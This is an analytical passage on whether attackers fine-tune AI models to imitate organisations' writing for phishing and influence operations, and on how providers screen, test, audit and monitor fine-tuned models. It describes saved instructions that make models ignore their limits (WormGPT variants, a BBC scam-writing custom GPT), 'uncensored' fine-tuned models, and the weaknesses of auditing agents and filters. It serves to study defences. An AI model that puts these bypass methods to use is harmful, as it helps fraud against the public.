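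The researchers also helped their emails reach the inbox. Bethany's team bypassed the university's mail filters, Czybik's team had their server put on the filter's approved list, and Heiding's team toned down the spam for their control group until email programs accepted it. The results therefore overstate how many people would click if filters blocked some of the messages. This overstatement may be small for well-written emails. When Czybik's team exposed 3,949 of theirs to the university's filter, it flagged one.

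Warnings, by contrast, lower the click rates. Braunschweig's staff received a notice about the training, with advice on spotting phishing, a week before the first message. Czybik and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people without a warning clicked more often, so their 10% is probably low for staff who are not expecting a test. A warning's effect on the ratio between the click rates for personalised and generic messages is less clear. The advice may have made staff better at spotting a password-reset scam but not much better at spotting a fake conference invitation.

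### An experiment that would isolate fine-tuning

To measure what fine-tuning adds, researchers would have to keep the facts, the request, the apparent sender and the link the same and vary only the writing. An organisation could run such a test within its existing security training, using four versions of each message:

- one by a current model with a good prompt that includes examples of the organisation's messages
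- one by the same model after fine-tuning on those examples
- one by a skilled human writer who has read them
- one by the member of staff who normally writes such messages

The staff member's version shows how much a model's imitation could improve. If people respond to it no more often than to the prompted model's version, a closer imitation would draw few extra responses. Otherwise, comparing the first three versions shows how much fine-tuning increases the response rate.

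The researchers would assign recipients at random and use many different messages, so that one unusually convincing email could not skew the result. Before sending anything, they would ask staff who know the organisation's writing to judge whether the tuned versions were closer to it. They would send some messages from an internal address and others from an outside one, to see whether style matters more when the address is doubtful. They would count how many people clicked, entered data, reported the message or contacted the supposed sender to check.

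The test would need a lot of people, because the effect of style is probably smaller than that of a personal detail. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the response rates for two versions, the number of recipients needed for each is roughly

$$n = \frac{7.84\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Using 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual threshold for significance. If 10% of people click on the prompted model's message and 12% on the tuned model's, the researchers need about 3,800 recipients for each version, or 7,700 in total, which is almost exactly the number of staff at Braunschweig. Testing all four versions would take about 15,000 people, and more to get separate results for internal and outside addresses. If they measured data entry instead, with rates of 5% and 6%, they would need about 8,100 people for each version.

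## What have attackers been seen doing?

Most of the impostors AI companies caught in 2026 used ordinary prompts. Some saved their instructions for reuse or had software send requests through an API, and a few ran open-weight models themselves. The investigators who reported the operations below describe no model fine-tuned on an organisation's writing, although attackers who trained one on their own computers would have been hard to find.

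### Eight operations that posed as organisations

OpenAI and Anthropic publish the most detailed accounts, because they can read what attackers asked their models to do. The table lists eight of the clearest cases in which someone used ChatGPT or Claude while posing as an organisation. Five come from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026), and the police impersonation comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026). The last two come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026.

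| Who the operators posed as | Real or invented? | How they used the model |
|---|---|---|
| The FBI's online crime centre, lawyers and at least six law firms | Both | Prompts |
| Law enforcement agencies | Real | Prompts |
| A Hong Kong consultancy | Invented | Prompts |
| An Indonesian dating agency | Invented | Prompts and a chatbot run through the API |
| News outlets in Argentina | Invented | Prompts |
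| News outlets in several African countries | Invented | Prompts |
| A Malaysian news site | Invented | Software that sent articles to the model for rewriting |
| A Swiss organisation and a Sudanese human rights group | Real | Saved instructions |

Neither company mentions fine-tuning in any of the eight cases, but this is weak evidence about how common it is. Even if 31% of such operations used fine-tuning, a random sample of eight would include none that did about one time in twenty. These eight were also not a random sample, because the companies chose them for being notable.

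Five of the eight operations invented the organisation they posed as, which made imitation much easier. An invented law firm, for example, has no house style to match and no real clients who could compare a message with its earlier letters.

The fake law firms offered to recover money for people who had already lost it to fraud. OpenAI found that the scammers used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages, sometimes asking for American English or a lawyer's style. A model can already write like a lawyer in general after pre-training, so the scammers would have needed examples only to match a particular firm's letters.

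The attackers also produced fake registration records and a fake membership card for the New York State Bar Association, and told victims that the International Criminal Court was supervising the work. The claim about the court would have been implausible however well it was written. The signs of fraud that OpenAI lists are missing bar licences, odd web addresses and street addresses that did not seem to exist, all of which are unrelated to writing style.

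The network in the July case, probably based in the Cambodian city of Poipet, accused people of serious crimes and told them they had to pay fines. Its members made images of forged passports and legal notices. In their messages, they mentioned hundreds of targets and individual losses of thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify the losses.

OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks, probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT for scripts, impersonation and translation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that attackers were fitting AI into their existing ways of working, and that more of them were using models from several companies.

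State hackers have used Google's Gemini in similar ways. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) warns that models can help attackers match the professional tone of a target organisation. The two groups it discusses used Gemini mainly for research, translation and inventing a pretext. One of them, a North Korean group that poses as corporate recruiters, looked up technical job roles and salaries. Salaries, like the library's opening hours, are facts that an attacker can't get right just by imitating tone.

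### House style from a prompt

Anthropic banned four accounts whose users wrote for Russian state media outlets such as Sputnik and RIA Novosti. Their work is the best evidence from real operations that prompting can produce text an organisation's own editors will accept. One user was a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova. Another worked for a state-owned broadcaster and used Claude to write news tickers, screen captions and voiceover scripts, at least one of which went on air. A post on Sputnik Africa's account matched Claude's text exactly.

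These users were writing for the outlets that published them, so they were not impostors. But colleagues who knew the house style let the text through, and a letter from the council is usually checked less strictly. The users were also professionals who knew what the outlet wanted and could correct a bad draft, while a fraudster outside the organisation would know less. News tickers and captions are short and formulaic, so the result is better evidence about routine notices than about a manager's private emails.

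### One activist's 8,400 posts

The closest example of style imitation in these reports involves a person rather than an organisation. Anthropic found that an operation it linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, had impersonated a real activist on Telegram. The operators had Claude read about 8,400 of the activist's posts to copy his style, then used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise AI was involved.

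This was in-context prompting, perhaps combined with notes that the software saved between sessions. The operators chose to prompt a stronger model, although they had good reasons to consider fine-tuning. They wanted to sound like one person in long exchanges with people who knew him. In the *Panza* experiment, 75 emails were enough to train a convincing model, and the operators had more than a hundred times as many messages. But the stronger model could also keep track of a conversation and work through a large archive, which a small tuned model would probably have done badly.

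Nobody has measured how closely the messages matched the activist's own. His contacts may have trusted the copied account and paid little attention to the writing, much as staff in the phishing experiments trusted an internal address. The impersonation accounts also sent a made-up news headline to more than 30 contacts at once, which did not require imitating his writing.

### Saved instructions in place of training

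Several operators built something close to a custom assistant, but ran it on their own software instead of a provider's assistant builder. The operation that copied the Swiss organisation's identity used a persona called "Deadshot". A file of standing instructions gave Claude the mission of undermining the Muslim Brotherhood in hundreds of sessions. Anthropic links the operation to officials of the United Arab Emirates with high confidence.

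The operator published human rights reports under the Swiss organisation's identity. They also used the name of a real Sudanese human rights group and wrote testimony for two people to deliver to the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic could not confirm that the testimony reached its audience. The names were useful because they appeared independent of the government, and a reader at the UN would have had little reason to compare the prose with the Swiss group's earlier reports.

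Saved instructions can also produce many voices. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented characters on over 20 dating apps. In two weeks in April 2026, the characters exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 users, an average of up to about 94 per user. The studio used written instructions rather than training a separate low-rank adaptation for each character, which would have taken more than 4,700 training runs. The model stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled. However, the characters were invented, so users could not compare them with how a real person writes.

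API access matters most when attackers want to produce text in large volumes. In Bangladesh, one person wrote a program that asked Claude for fake political news in fixed batches and rotated through 29 accounts. It produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories. The operator wanted them to be simple enough for readers in villages to understand, which a one-sentence instruction can specify.

Anthropic's cases also include stolen API keys, mostly used by people breaking into computers. A lone French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. Members of a separate group used a victim's key for about three weeks, partly to keep building a shop for stolen payment cards, with a web address that imitated that of the French national police. Anthropic thinks the address was branding for criminal customers, not an attempt to deceive the public. Anthropic does not report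 that the thieves used a victim's fine-tuned model or copied the victim's letters.

Attackers who need more than simple prompts seem to be moving towards agents, which are models that carry out a series of steps on their own. Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote in November 2026 that attackers increasingly use groups of agents working together. This automates more of their work without requiring them to change a model's weights.

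### What is under the WormGPT label?

Criminals can also buy a product advertised as a special model. The best known is WormGPT, which went on sale on criminal forums in 2023. Its seller said it was GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021, fine-tuned on material about malware. Even if that is true, training on malware would not teach it how a particular bank writes to its customers.

In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two products sold under the name WormGPT after the original had ended. One passed requests to Grok, xAI's commercial model, and the other ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. Both used saved instructions that told the model to ignore its usual limits. Cato concluded that the sellers had adapted existing models, possibly with some fine-tuning, rather than building new ones.

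Xanthorox, a newer product, follows the same pattern. Its sellers claim to offer an independent model, but Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the service depends on commercial APIs and openly available software. The buyer gets something like a custom assistant, plus access to a provider's model through somebody else's account.

Sellers have a reason to exaggerate, because a buyer who knew that the product was a well-known model with a page of instructions might write the instructions themselves. Customers also find it hard to check what they have bought. Anthropic describes a group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model, while stealing their Claude logins. If criminals cannot tell which model is answering them, their reviews of a "specially trained" model are poor evidence that it was specially trained.

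Sandle (2026), in *AI-as-a-service*, reports threat intelligence from October 2026 that criminals were trading prompts, deepfake tools and access to AI, and putting less effort into building their own models. They mainly wanted to carry out familiar frauds on a larger scale. Their preference makes sense because a prompt is easy to copy, works on the newest model and costs nothing to store.

### Phishing services with a writing tool

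The newest commercial products combine an AI writing tool with other phishing services. Athena StealthRoute, which the security company Abnormal AI first noticed in August 2026, sells web addresses, campaign materials and a way to monitor visitors. Its "AI Studio" has six workflows. Five generate phishing messages and supporting material for different pretexts and audiences, and the sixth generates harmless-looking pages to mislead security scanners. The service doesn't include tools for stealing passwords, so customers have to get those elsewhere.

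Abnormal AI counted about 89,700 messages containing the distinctive links of a phishing-as-a-service platform (Maundrill, 2026, *New PhaaS Platform Uses AI to Craft Phishing Lures and Mask Malicious*). They reached around 2,280 organisations in the United States and Europe in the six months to 9 October, an average of about 39 messages each.

The links show that Athena's customers sent the messages, but its AI may not have written them, because customers can also use the ready-made materials or write messages by hand. It is also unclear from Abnormal AI's description what model the studio runs on. The six task-specific workflows could easily be made from six sets of saved instructions, without training a separate model for each. None of the workflows is for a named bank or council, although customers can ask for content to suit their own pretext.

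Another service, EvilTokens, grew quickly in the first half of the year. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Organised crime operating like a tech startup*, reports that its AI-enabled attacks rose by 1,380% in 2026 and that AI helped both increase and personalise them. That is nearly fifteen times as many attacks, but the percentage alone doesn't show whether they rose from 10 to 148 or from 10,000 to 148,000. The personalisation is not evidence that the service had learned to write like the supposed sender.

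Services like these may still matter more than a handful of expert impostors. They provide a writing tool, and everything else a phishing campaign needs, to people who would never train a model. According to Abnormal AI, varied wording also makes it harder for defenders to link messages from the same campaign. This helps a fraudster even if the messages don't sound like the organisation they claim to come from.

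### CopyCop and the imitation newsrooms

CopyCop, a pro-Russian network of imitation news sites, is the strongest counterexample to this pattern of attackers using saved prompts with models hosted by AI companies. The security company Recorded Future reported in 2025 that the network was running open-weight models itself instead of relying on Western AI companies. It identified the models as "uncensored" versions of Meta's Llama 3, which someone had altered to refuse fewer requests.

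People usually remove a model's refusals by fine-tuning it, so CopyCop probably used fine-tuned models. That training would not have taught the models to write like *Le Monde* or a local American newspaper, but CopyCop could set an article's tone with a prompt, as the other operators did. The case shows that an organised group can produce imitation journalism without a provider, but it is not evidence that the group trained a model on any newspaper's style.

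Other operators built imitation newsrooms with hosted models. Anthropic found one that ran about 70 invented local news sites with made-up journalists. Investigators noticed the network after its sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. The Malaysian site in the table took real local reporting, had Claude rewrite it several times and published it under false names. It also reprinted Russian and Chinese state media without crediting the sources.

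Publishing a lot of articles does not necessarily bring readers. The Malaysian operation had about a thousand fake accounts to promote its material, but Anthropic found no sign that the material had spread to genuine communities. The Argentinian pages typically had a few hundred followers. OpenAI found that posts from the same AI-written batch could get tens of thousands of views or almost none, and thought this was probably mainly because some of the accounts posting them were more popular than others. We therefore can't infer much from CopyCop's choice of model about how many people read its articles.

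The operations that OpenAI rated highest for reach got their articles into real news outlets. A Russian operation placed work by "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a Norwegian-trained academic, on African news sites. OpenAI found 53 articles under his name but no credible evidence that he existed. The user asked ChatGPT to write like a human journalist, and somebody removed punctuation that might suggest AI from one article, leaving a garbled sentence on a Ghanaian site. These efforts were meant to hide the use of AI rather than to match a newspaper's house style, which the operation did not have to imitate once a real outlet had published the article.

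Some media impersonation hardly depends on writing, because a viewer who recognises the logo and the voice will probably not study the script. In its May issue, Google Threat Intelligence Group described videos from Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign that has long used the branding of news organisations. The makers took a genuine video and added new images and false audio, apparently using AI to clone real journalists' voices.

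### Other attackers who run their own models

OpenAI learned about another user of local models because that person also used ChatGPT. The user, who was linked to Chinese law enforcement, asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The same person later used ChatGPT to edit progress reports on what Chinese officials called "cyber special operations". Those reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model, and that the wider effort used locally run AI, especially Chinese models.

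The reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and tactics that included forging documents and impersonating American officials. They do not establish that a local model wrote the forgeries, or that anyone had fine-tuned one. But they do show that a refusal may achieve little against a well-funded group, and that what a provider knows can depend heavily on a user's carelessness. OpenAI would not have learned about the rest if this person had also edited the progress reports on a local model.

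Cheap open models are now part of ordinary cybercrime too. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned of a marked rise since September in attacks using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The centre considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind. Its warning concerns hacking, but anyone who has set up an open model for that could easily use it to forge letters.

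Google reports fine-tuning in a different kind of misuse, called distillation, in which someone asks a strong model a very large number of questions and trains a weaker model on the answers. One campaign sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts, apparently to copy its reasoning in languages other than English. Those responsible for distillation were mostly private companies and researchers, who wanted the model's abilities rather than its writing style. Some people willing to break a provider's rules therefore know how to fine-tune, but the ones Google caught had a more valuable use for the skill than imitating an organisation.

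### How much could investigators have missed?

Providers can see only what happens on their own services. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* points out that capable attackers may choose open-weight models or another provider to avoid being watched. These attackers are also the most likely to be able to fine-tune a model.

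Uneven detection could make fine-tuning look much rarer than it is, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that 20 of every 100 impostors fine-tune an open-weight model on their own computers, and the other 80 prompt a hosted one. If investigators catch 30% of those who prompt but 1% of those who fine-tune, they will find an average of 24 of the first group and 0.2 of the second. About one published case in 120 would then involve fine-tuning, although a fifth of the impostors were doing it.

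The bias is smaller for fine-tuning on a hosted service. OpenAI held its customers' training examples, so it was the best placed of the companies here to find a fraudster who had uploaded a bank's letters, and such a case would have been unusual enough to publish. OpenAI published no such case, which is some evidence that hosted fine-tuning was rare among the impostors it caught. Anthropic published none either, but this is weaker evidence because customers fine-tune Claude through Amazon.

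Figures on phishing have a similar weakness. Mishcon de Reya reports that, among 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned, 67.3% used AI to write malware, while the use of AI for phishing fell by 8.6%. The firm thinks attackers had moved on to more useful tasks. They may instead have switched to cheaper models for phishing, since almost any model can write a phishing email but good malware requires a better one. Data on accounts banned by Anthropic cannot show which explanation is right.

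Security companies can find attackers whom no provider sees, as Recorded Future did with CopyCop. But they sell defences, and reporting on a product with an "AI Studio" advertises those defences better than reporting on a fraudster with an old template. This should lead them to overstate the use of AI. They would also have a reason to publicise a model trained on a real company's letters if they found one, so the absence of one from their reports makes it a little less likely that such models are common.

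Successful attacks are the hardest to count. Investigators usually start from something that went wrong, such as a complaint, a tip from another company or 70 news sites publishing the same article at once. A false invoice that reads exactly like a supplier's real ones may be paid without anyone noticing. Even if somebody discovers the fraud months later, investigators can rarely tell from the text whether a fine-tuned model, a prompted model or a person wrote it. Police who seize the fraudster's computer would have a better chance of finding out, because a fine-tuned model leaves behind a file of weights and often the documents used to train it.

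## What do providers check before a customised model can be used?

Providers that host fine-tuning receive the training documents before the model exists, so they could stop an impostor before any fake letters are sent. In practice, they mostly look for material that is harmful in itself, such as violence, hatred or sexual content. A bank's payment reminders contain none of these, so the checks are unlikely to flag an impostor who uploads them.

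The customer first accepts the provider's terms of use. The provider then screens the training data, tests the finished model and monitors how the customer uses it. OpenAI will screen new training jobs only until 15 December 2026, when it ends self-serve fine-tuning, but Microsoft has a similar procedure for the models it hosts.

### What the terms of use forbid

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid fraud, but their rules on impersonation differ.

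| Company | Rule on impersonation | Does it name organisations? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bans "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" | No, but the ban is general |
| Anthropic | Bans impersonating real people, organisations or media outlets to mislead people about who is behind a message | Yes |
| Google | Bans impersonating an individual, living or dead, in order to deceive | No |

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, do not define impersonation. Anthropic's more detailed *Usage Policy* also bans building tools for "scaled impersonation" and making websites that mimic real ones for phishing, but allows clearly labelled parody. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that the company already prohibited networks of fake accounts and news sites, but had spread the rules across several sections. It combined them into one section, which took effect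 on 12 November. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) covers a fake letter from a bank under its bans on fraud, scams and phishing.

These differences affect what each company has to find out before it can act. A library's press officer writes in the library's name every day, so writing as an organisation can't be an offence in itself. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies*, which covers a product that carries out tasks online, forbids impersonating people or organisations only when it is done "without consent or legal right". To enforce this rule, OpenAI has to find out whether the customer has permission.

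Anthropic needs evidence that the customer means to mislead somebody. Its ban on tools for large-scale impersonation could let it act before such a tool has sent any messages. Google would have to show that a fake letter was part of a fraud or another deception. That is easy if the letter asks for money but harder if it falsely announces that a branch is closing.

Requiring developers to accept terms of use doesn't stop a fraudster, who will simply accept them. According to OpenAI's policy changelog, in 2022 the company also ran an "App Review", in which developers submitted their applications for approval. That October it let them launch without waiting for a decision, and in November it stopped requiring them to register applications, relying instead on automated and manual monitoring. Reviewing each application is slow and expensive, but it lets the provider ask whose name will appear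 on the messages the application produces.

An imitated organisation might also complain to the provider. Google has a complaint form for people whose likeness someone has used without consent, but it isn't much use to a bank because Google accepts only complaints about images and videos, from people with personal accounts in regions where it can verify them by selfie.

### Screening the training data

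After a customer uploads a training file, the provider's software searches it for forbidden content. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a check for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If the software finds harmful content above a set severity threshold, the job fails before training starts, and Microsoft tells the customer which categories caused it to fail. Customers can't change the thresholds, and Microsoft doesn't charge them for a job that fails this way.

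OpenAI also blocks some training files. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on its developer forum, a customer quotes the company's message, which gives two possible reasons: the file contains too many examples that break OpenAI's policies, or it is meant to train a model whose output would break them. Since those policies ban impersonation, the second reason could in principle cover an impostor's file. The message does not explain how OpenAI would recognise such a file.

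The customer in that thread insisted that the file was harmless and had checked it with OpenAI's own moderation model, which flagged nothing. Microsoft customers have had similar trouble. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, describes a job that failed because the software flagged 70 items as violent. The organisation was building a classifier and needed those examples. It already had permission to change the content filters on a deployed model, but that permission did not cover the training data.

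These are customers' own accounts of their files, and people whose fine-tuning jobs run smoothly seldom post about it. But they illustrate a basic problem with this kind of screening. Software that looks for harmful words will also find them in honest work, such as the files a library might use to train a model to sort crime novels.

A training file can also be more dangerous than any single example in it. In *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues showed that checks that judge examples one at a time cannot stop every attack.

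### Adding safety examples during training

Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) reported that fine-tuning could make early models less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the customer's data was harmless.

One defence is to mix safety examples into the customer's data. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, list it among the methods that change the training itself instead of looking for bad customers. Suppose the library uploads 300 notices. The provider adds 30 examples of its own, each pairing a dangerous request with a polite refusal, and trains the model on all 330. In simplified form, training then minimises

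$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mixed}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{customer}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safety}}(\theta)$$

The first term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the library's notices. The second is the same loss calculated on the provider's refusals, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Training on the first term alone can make refusals less likely if this happens to help with the notices. The second term penalises such changes, so the model tends to learn the house style in some other way. If $\lambda$ is too large, the model may learn the style less well or start refusing ordinary requests.

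Adding safety examples to the training data can keep a tuned model from explaining how to make a weapon, but it does little to prevent impersonation. A model can write a perfect payment reminder and still refuse every dangerous request, so training can reduce the loss on both the customer's examples and the safety examples. The provider could add examples in which the model refuses to write as a bank, but the model would then also refuse to write letters for a bank that had paid for that service.

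### Testing the finished model

Both companies test the finished model before the customer can use it. Microsoft's software holds simulated conversations with the model and checks its answers for the same four kinds of harm it looks for in the training data. If the rate of harmful answers is above an acceptable level, Microsoft does not let the customer deploy the model.

OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories.

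| OpenAI's category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| advice | Advice or guidance that breaks OpenAI's policies |
| harassment/threatening | Harassment that includes violence or serious harm |
| hate | Hatred based on traits such as race, religion or disability |
| hate/threatening | Hatred that includes violence or serious harm |
| highly-sensitive | Highly sensitive data that breaks OpenAI's policies |
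| illicit | Advice or instructions on committing illicit acts, such as shoplifting |
| propaganda | Praise or help for an ideology that breaks OpenAI's policies |
| self-harm/instructions | Encouragement or instructions for self-harm |
| self-harm/intent | Statements by a speaker who is harming themselves or means to |
| sensitive | Sensitive data that breaks OpenAI's policies |
| sexual/minors | Sexual content involving anyone under 18 |
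| sexual | Content meant to arouse, or that promotes sexual services |
| violence | Death, violence or physical injury |

Each category has its own pass threshold. If too many of the model's answers fail in any one category, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories it failed. OpenAI does not give the thresholds in its guide. If the limit for violence were 5 failures in 100 answers, for example, a model with 6 would be blocked even if it had no failures in the other twelve categories.

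The list of 13 is current, because it appears in the same guide as OpenAI's notice that the service is closing. Microsoft's description was written before the company offered GPT-4.1, since it presents GPT-4o and GPT-4 as the most advanced models a customer can tune. Microsoft may have added categories since then.

A job log that a customer posted in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3* confirms that OpenAI creates the model before evaluating it. The test's name, refusals_v3, suggests that OpenAI checks, at least in part, whether the model still refuses requests that it should refuse.

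The tests are also sometimes wrong. In another forum thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a model had failed even though it was trained on the same data and settings as one that had passed. OpenAI replied that it had released an update to prevent this from happening again.

### The same file from two customers

Neither OpenAI's 13 categories nor Microsoft's four include fraud or impersonation, though some of OpenAI's cover related behaviour. A model that explained how to run an invoice scam might fail under "illicit", and one that gave out account numbers might fail under "sensitive". But there is no reason to expect either from a model trained on a bank's ordinary letters, since it writes ordinary letters too.

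Adding a fourteenth category called "impersonation" would not solve the problem. Suppose a bank uploads its style guide and 300 old letters, and an impostor uploads the same documents from another account. A test of the data must give both uploads the same result, and if the training settings are also the same, the two models will be practically identical.

Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, makes this precise:

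$$\frac{P(\text{impostor} \mid \text{result})}{P(\text{owner} \mid \text{result})} = \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{impostor})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{owner})} \times \frac{P(\text{impostor})}{P(\text{owner})}$$

The last fraction is the odds, before the test, that the customer is an impostor. The fraction before it is how often impostors get a particular result, divided by how often owners do. If impostors and owners submit identical files, this fraction equals 1 for any test of the file, however clever, so the test doesn't change the odds.

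In practice, an impostor may upload a more suspicious file, such as one containing letters from four unrelated banks or notices that ask customers for their passwords. A provider could reasonably flag either. The argument applies only to a file that the real organisation might have uploaded itself. The provider can't tell from such a file whether the customer is the organisation or an impostor, so it needs other information, such as who the customer is or what the letters are for.

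Microsoft lists manipulation among the risks of tuned models, so its omission from the categories Microsoft checks is probably deliberate. The company's software can detect a violent passage from the text alone, but detecting a fake payment reminder requires information about who sent it.

### An auditing agent

Egler and colleagues tried a more thorough check, in which a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, audited a fine-tuned model before its release. The auditor had access to the training data, the fine-tuned model and the original model. It could read individual training examples, get a summary of the whole file, put the same question to both models and compare their answers, and run a standard set of 330 harmful requests. It could also write small programs and adapt its tests to what it found in the data. It then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

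The team tested the auditor on eight harmful jobs, copied from attacks in earlier research, and five harmless ones. Basic moderation of the training data did not detect the attacks. Each version of the auditor examined every job 20 times, for a total of 160 audits of harmful jobs and 100 of harmless ones.

| Version of the auditor | Harmful jobs detected with no false alarms | With 1% false alarms | With 5% false alarms |
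|---|---|---|---|
| Reads data and questions the models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Ten audits reviewed by an eleventh | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

The false-alarm rate is the share of audits of harmless jobs in which the auditor flags the job. Raising the score at which a provider blocks a job lowers this rate but lets more attacks through.

In the last version, ten auditors that could read the data and question the models examined the job separately. An eleventh read their reports and did its own investigation. This setup caught almost half of the attacks and raised no false alarms in 100 audits of harmless jobs. The true false-alarm rate could still be about 3%, and because the 100 audits covered only five different jobs, a sixth might have been flagged every time.

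The auditor rated some of the harmless jobs as risky. It often gave high scores to a model trained on questions about proteins and disease because it mistook the training data for false medical information. Its suspicion of a model trained in Kashmiri had some basis, since that model occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, though nobody had meant any harm.

Auditing costs little compared with training. An audit by the simplest version in the table took about 24 steps and cost about $1, while the team paid OpenAI an average of $120 for each fine-tuning run. The versions that caught more attacks cost more, and running ten audits plus a review probably costs more than $10.

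None of the eight harmful jobs was an attempt to imitate an organisation. The attacks made models comply with dangerous requests or behave badly in other ways, and the auditor was instructed to look for this. It would probably give a low score to a model trained on a bank's letters, which would be correct under its instructions. An auditor might do better if the provider also told it who owned the account, because it could then notice, for example, that a customer registered as a landscape gardener had uploaded 300 letters from a bank. Egler and colleagues did not test this.

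### Ten malicious jobs in ten thousand

Even a much more accurate check would produce mostly false alarms if malicious jobs are rare. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 fine-tuning jobs, 10 of them malicious, and its check detects 90% of the malicious jobs and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. It would flag 9 malicious jobs and about 500 honest ones. These numbers are invented, but the detection rate is higher than any the auditing agent achieved.

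The check catches 9 of the 10 malicious jobs. It also flags 5% of the 9,990 honest jobs, which is about 500, so the provider has about 509 flagged jobs. The share of them that are malicious is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 10}{0.9 \times 10 + 0.05 \times 9{,}990} \approx \frac{9}{509} \approx 1.8\%$$

If the provider blocks every flagged job, it turns away about 55 honest customers for each malicious one. If staff instead spend twenty minutes reviewing each flagged job, they need about 170 hours. Neither approach stops the tenth malicious job, because it was never flagged.

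Lowering the false-alarm rate helps more than raising the detection rate. At the auditing agent's 56.2% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate, the provider would catch five or six malicious jobs and flag about 100 honest ones, so about one in 19 flagged jobs would be malicious. If the version with no false alarms in testing actually had a 3% false-alarm rate, it would flag about 300 honest jobs and catch five malicious ones.

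A second check on the flagged jobs could also help, though it would probably make mistakes related to those of the first. A bank's letters that pass one test of their content are likely to pass another, and violent examples meant for training a classifier will be flagged by both. If the mistakes were unrelated and the second check were as accurate as the first, about 8 malicious jobs and 25 honest ones would remain flagged, few enough for staff to review easily.

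Impersonation is even harder to detect, because the check may be no more likely to flag an impostor than the real organisation. If one job in 1,000 is malicious and the check flags 5% of malicious and legitimate jobs alike, about one flagged job in 1,000 will be malicious, the same proportion as if the provider had chosen jobs at random.

### Monitoring how customers use the model

Once the customer starts using the model, the provider can see possible signs of misuse that were not in the training file. The customer might generate letters in the names of a dozen unrelated banks, or request replies to people who doubt that a letter is genuine. Each request could have an innocent purpose, but together they are suspicious.

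Anthropic has a team that monitors use, and it can warn customers, slow or limit their access, or close their accounts. Its policy also applies to customers who use Claude through a cloud company, which is how customers fine-tune it. According to Google's help page on enforcement, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google combines automated systems with human review. It notifies people who break the rules and may restrict their accounts if they do it again. Customers of Google and OpenAI can appeal.

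Monitoring depends on the provider knowing whose requests it is reading, and it cannot know this when access is resold. Since November, OpenAI has required companies to get its approval before reselling direct access to its models, and Anthropic bans unauthorised resale.

Monitoring is also the slowest check, because the provider has to wait for suspicious behaviour. *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (Sophia, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the fake Indonesian dating agency had probably defrauded hundreds of men a month. OpenAI banned the accounts, but too late for many of the victims.

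A careful impostor who asks a tuned model for 50 routine reminders may never look suspicious, because the fraudulent part could be a payment address that the impostor adds later on a computer the provider can't see.

### Review of custom assistants

Custom assistants don't go through these training checks, but the provider can review their saved instructions and files. In December 2023, a month after OpenAI introduced custom GPTs, the BBC tested how well this review worked.

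For *ChatGPT tool could be abused by scammers and hackers* (2023), BBC reporters paid £20 for a month of ChatGPT and built a private assistant called Crafty Emails. They gave it material on social engineering (manipulating people into unsafe actions) and asked for several common types of scam message, which it wrote convincingly in several languages. The BBC found that the custom assistant did nearly everything it was asked, though it sometimes added that scams were unethical. The ordinary version of ChatGPT refused most of the same requests.

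The BBC found that saved instructions and files could get a model to do things it otherwise refused to do. OpenAI replied that it was investigating how to make its systems more robust. This was one test of a model OpenAI has long since replaced, so it is weak evidence about current assistants. The scams in the test were also general, and the BBC did not try to copy a particular organisation's style.

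When OpenAI opened its public store for custom GPTs in January 2024, it announced a new system of human and automated review and required builders to verify a name or website before publishing (*Introducing the GPT Store*). OpenAI's current procedure, described in *Sharing and publishing GPTs*, includes automatic checks before a GPT is shared more widely. If OpenAI blocks publication, the builder can change the GPT, appeal, or keep using it privately.

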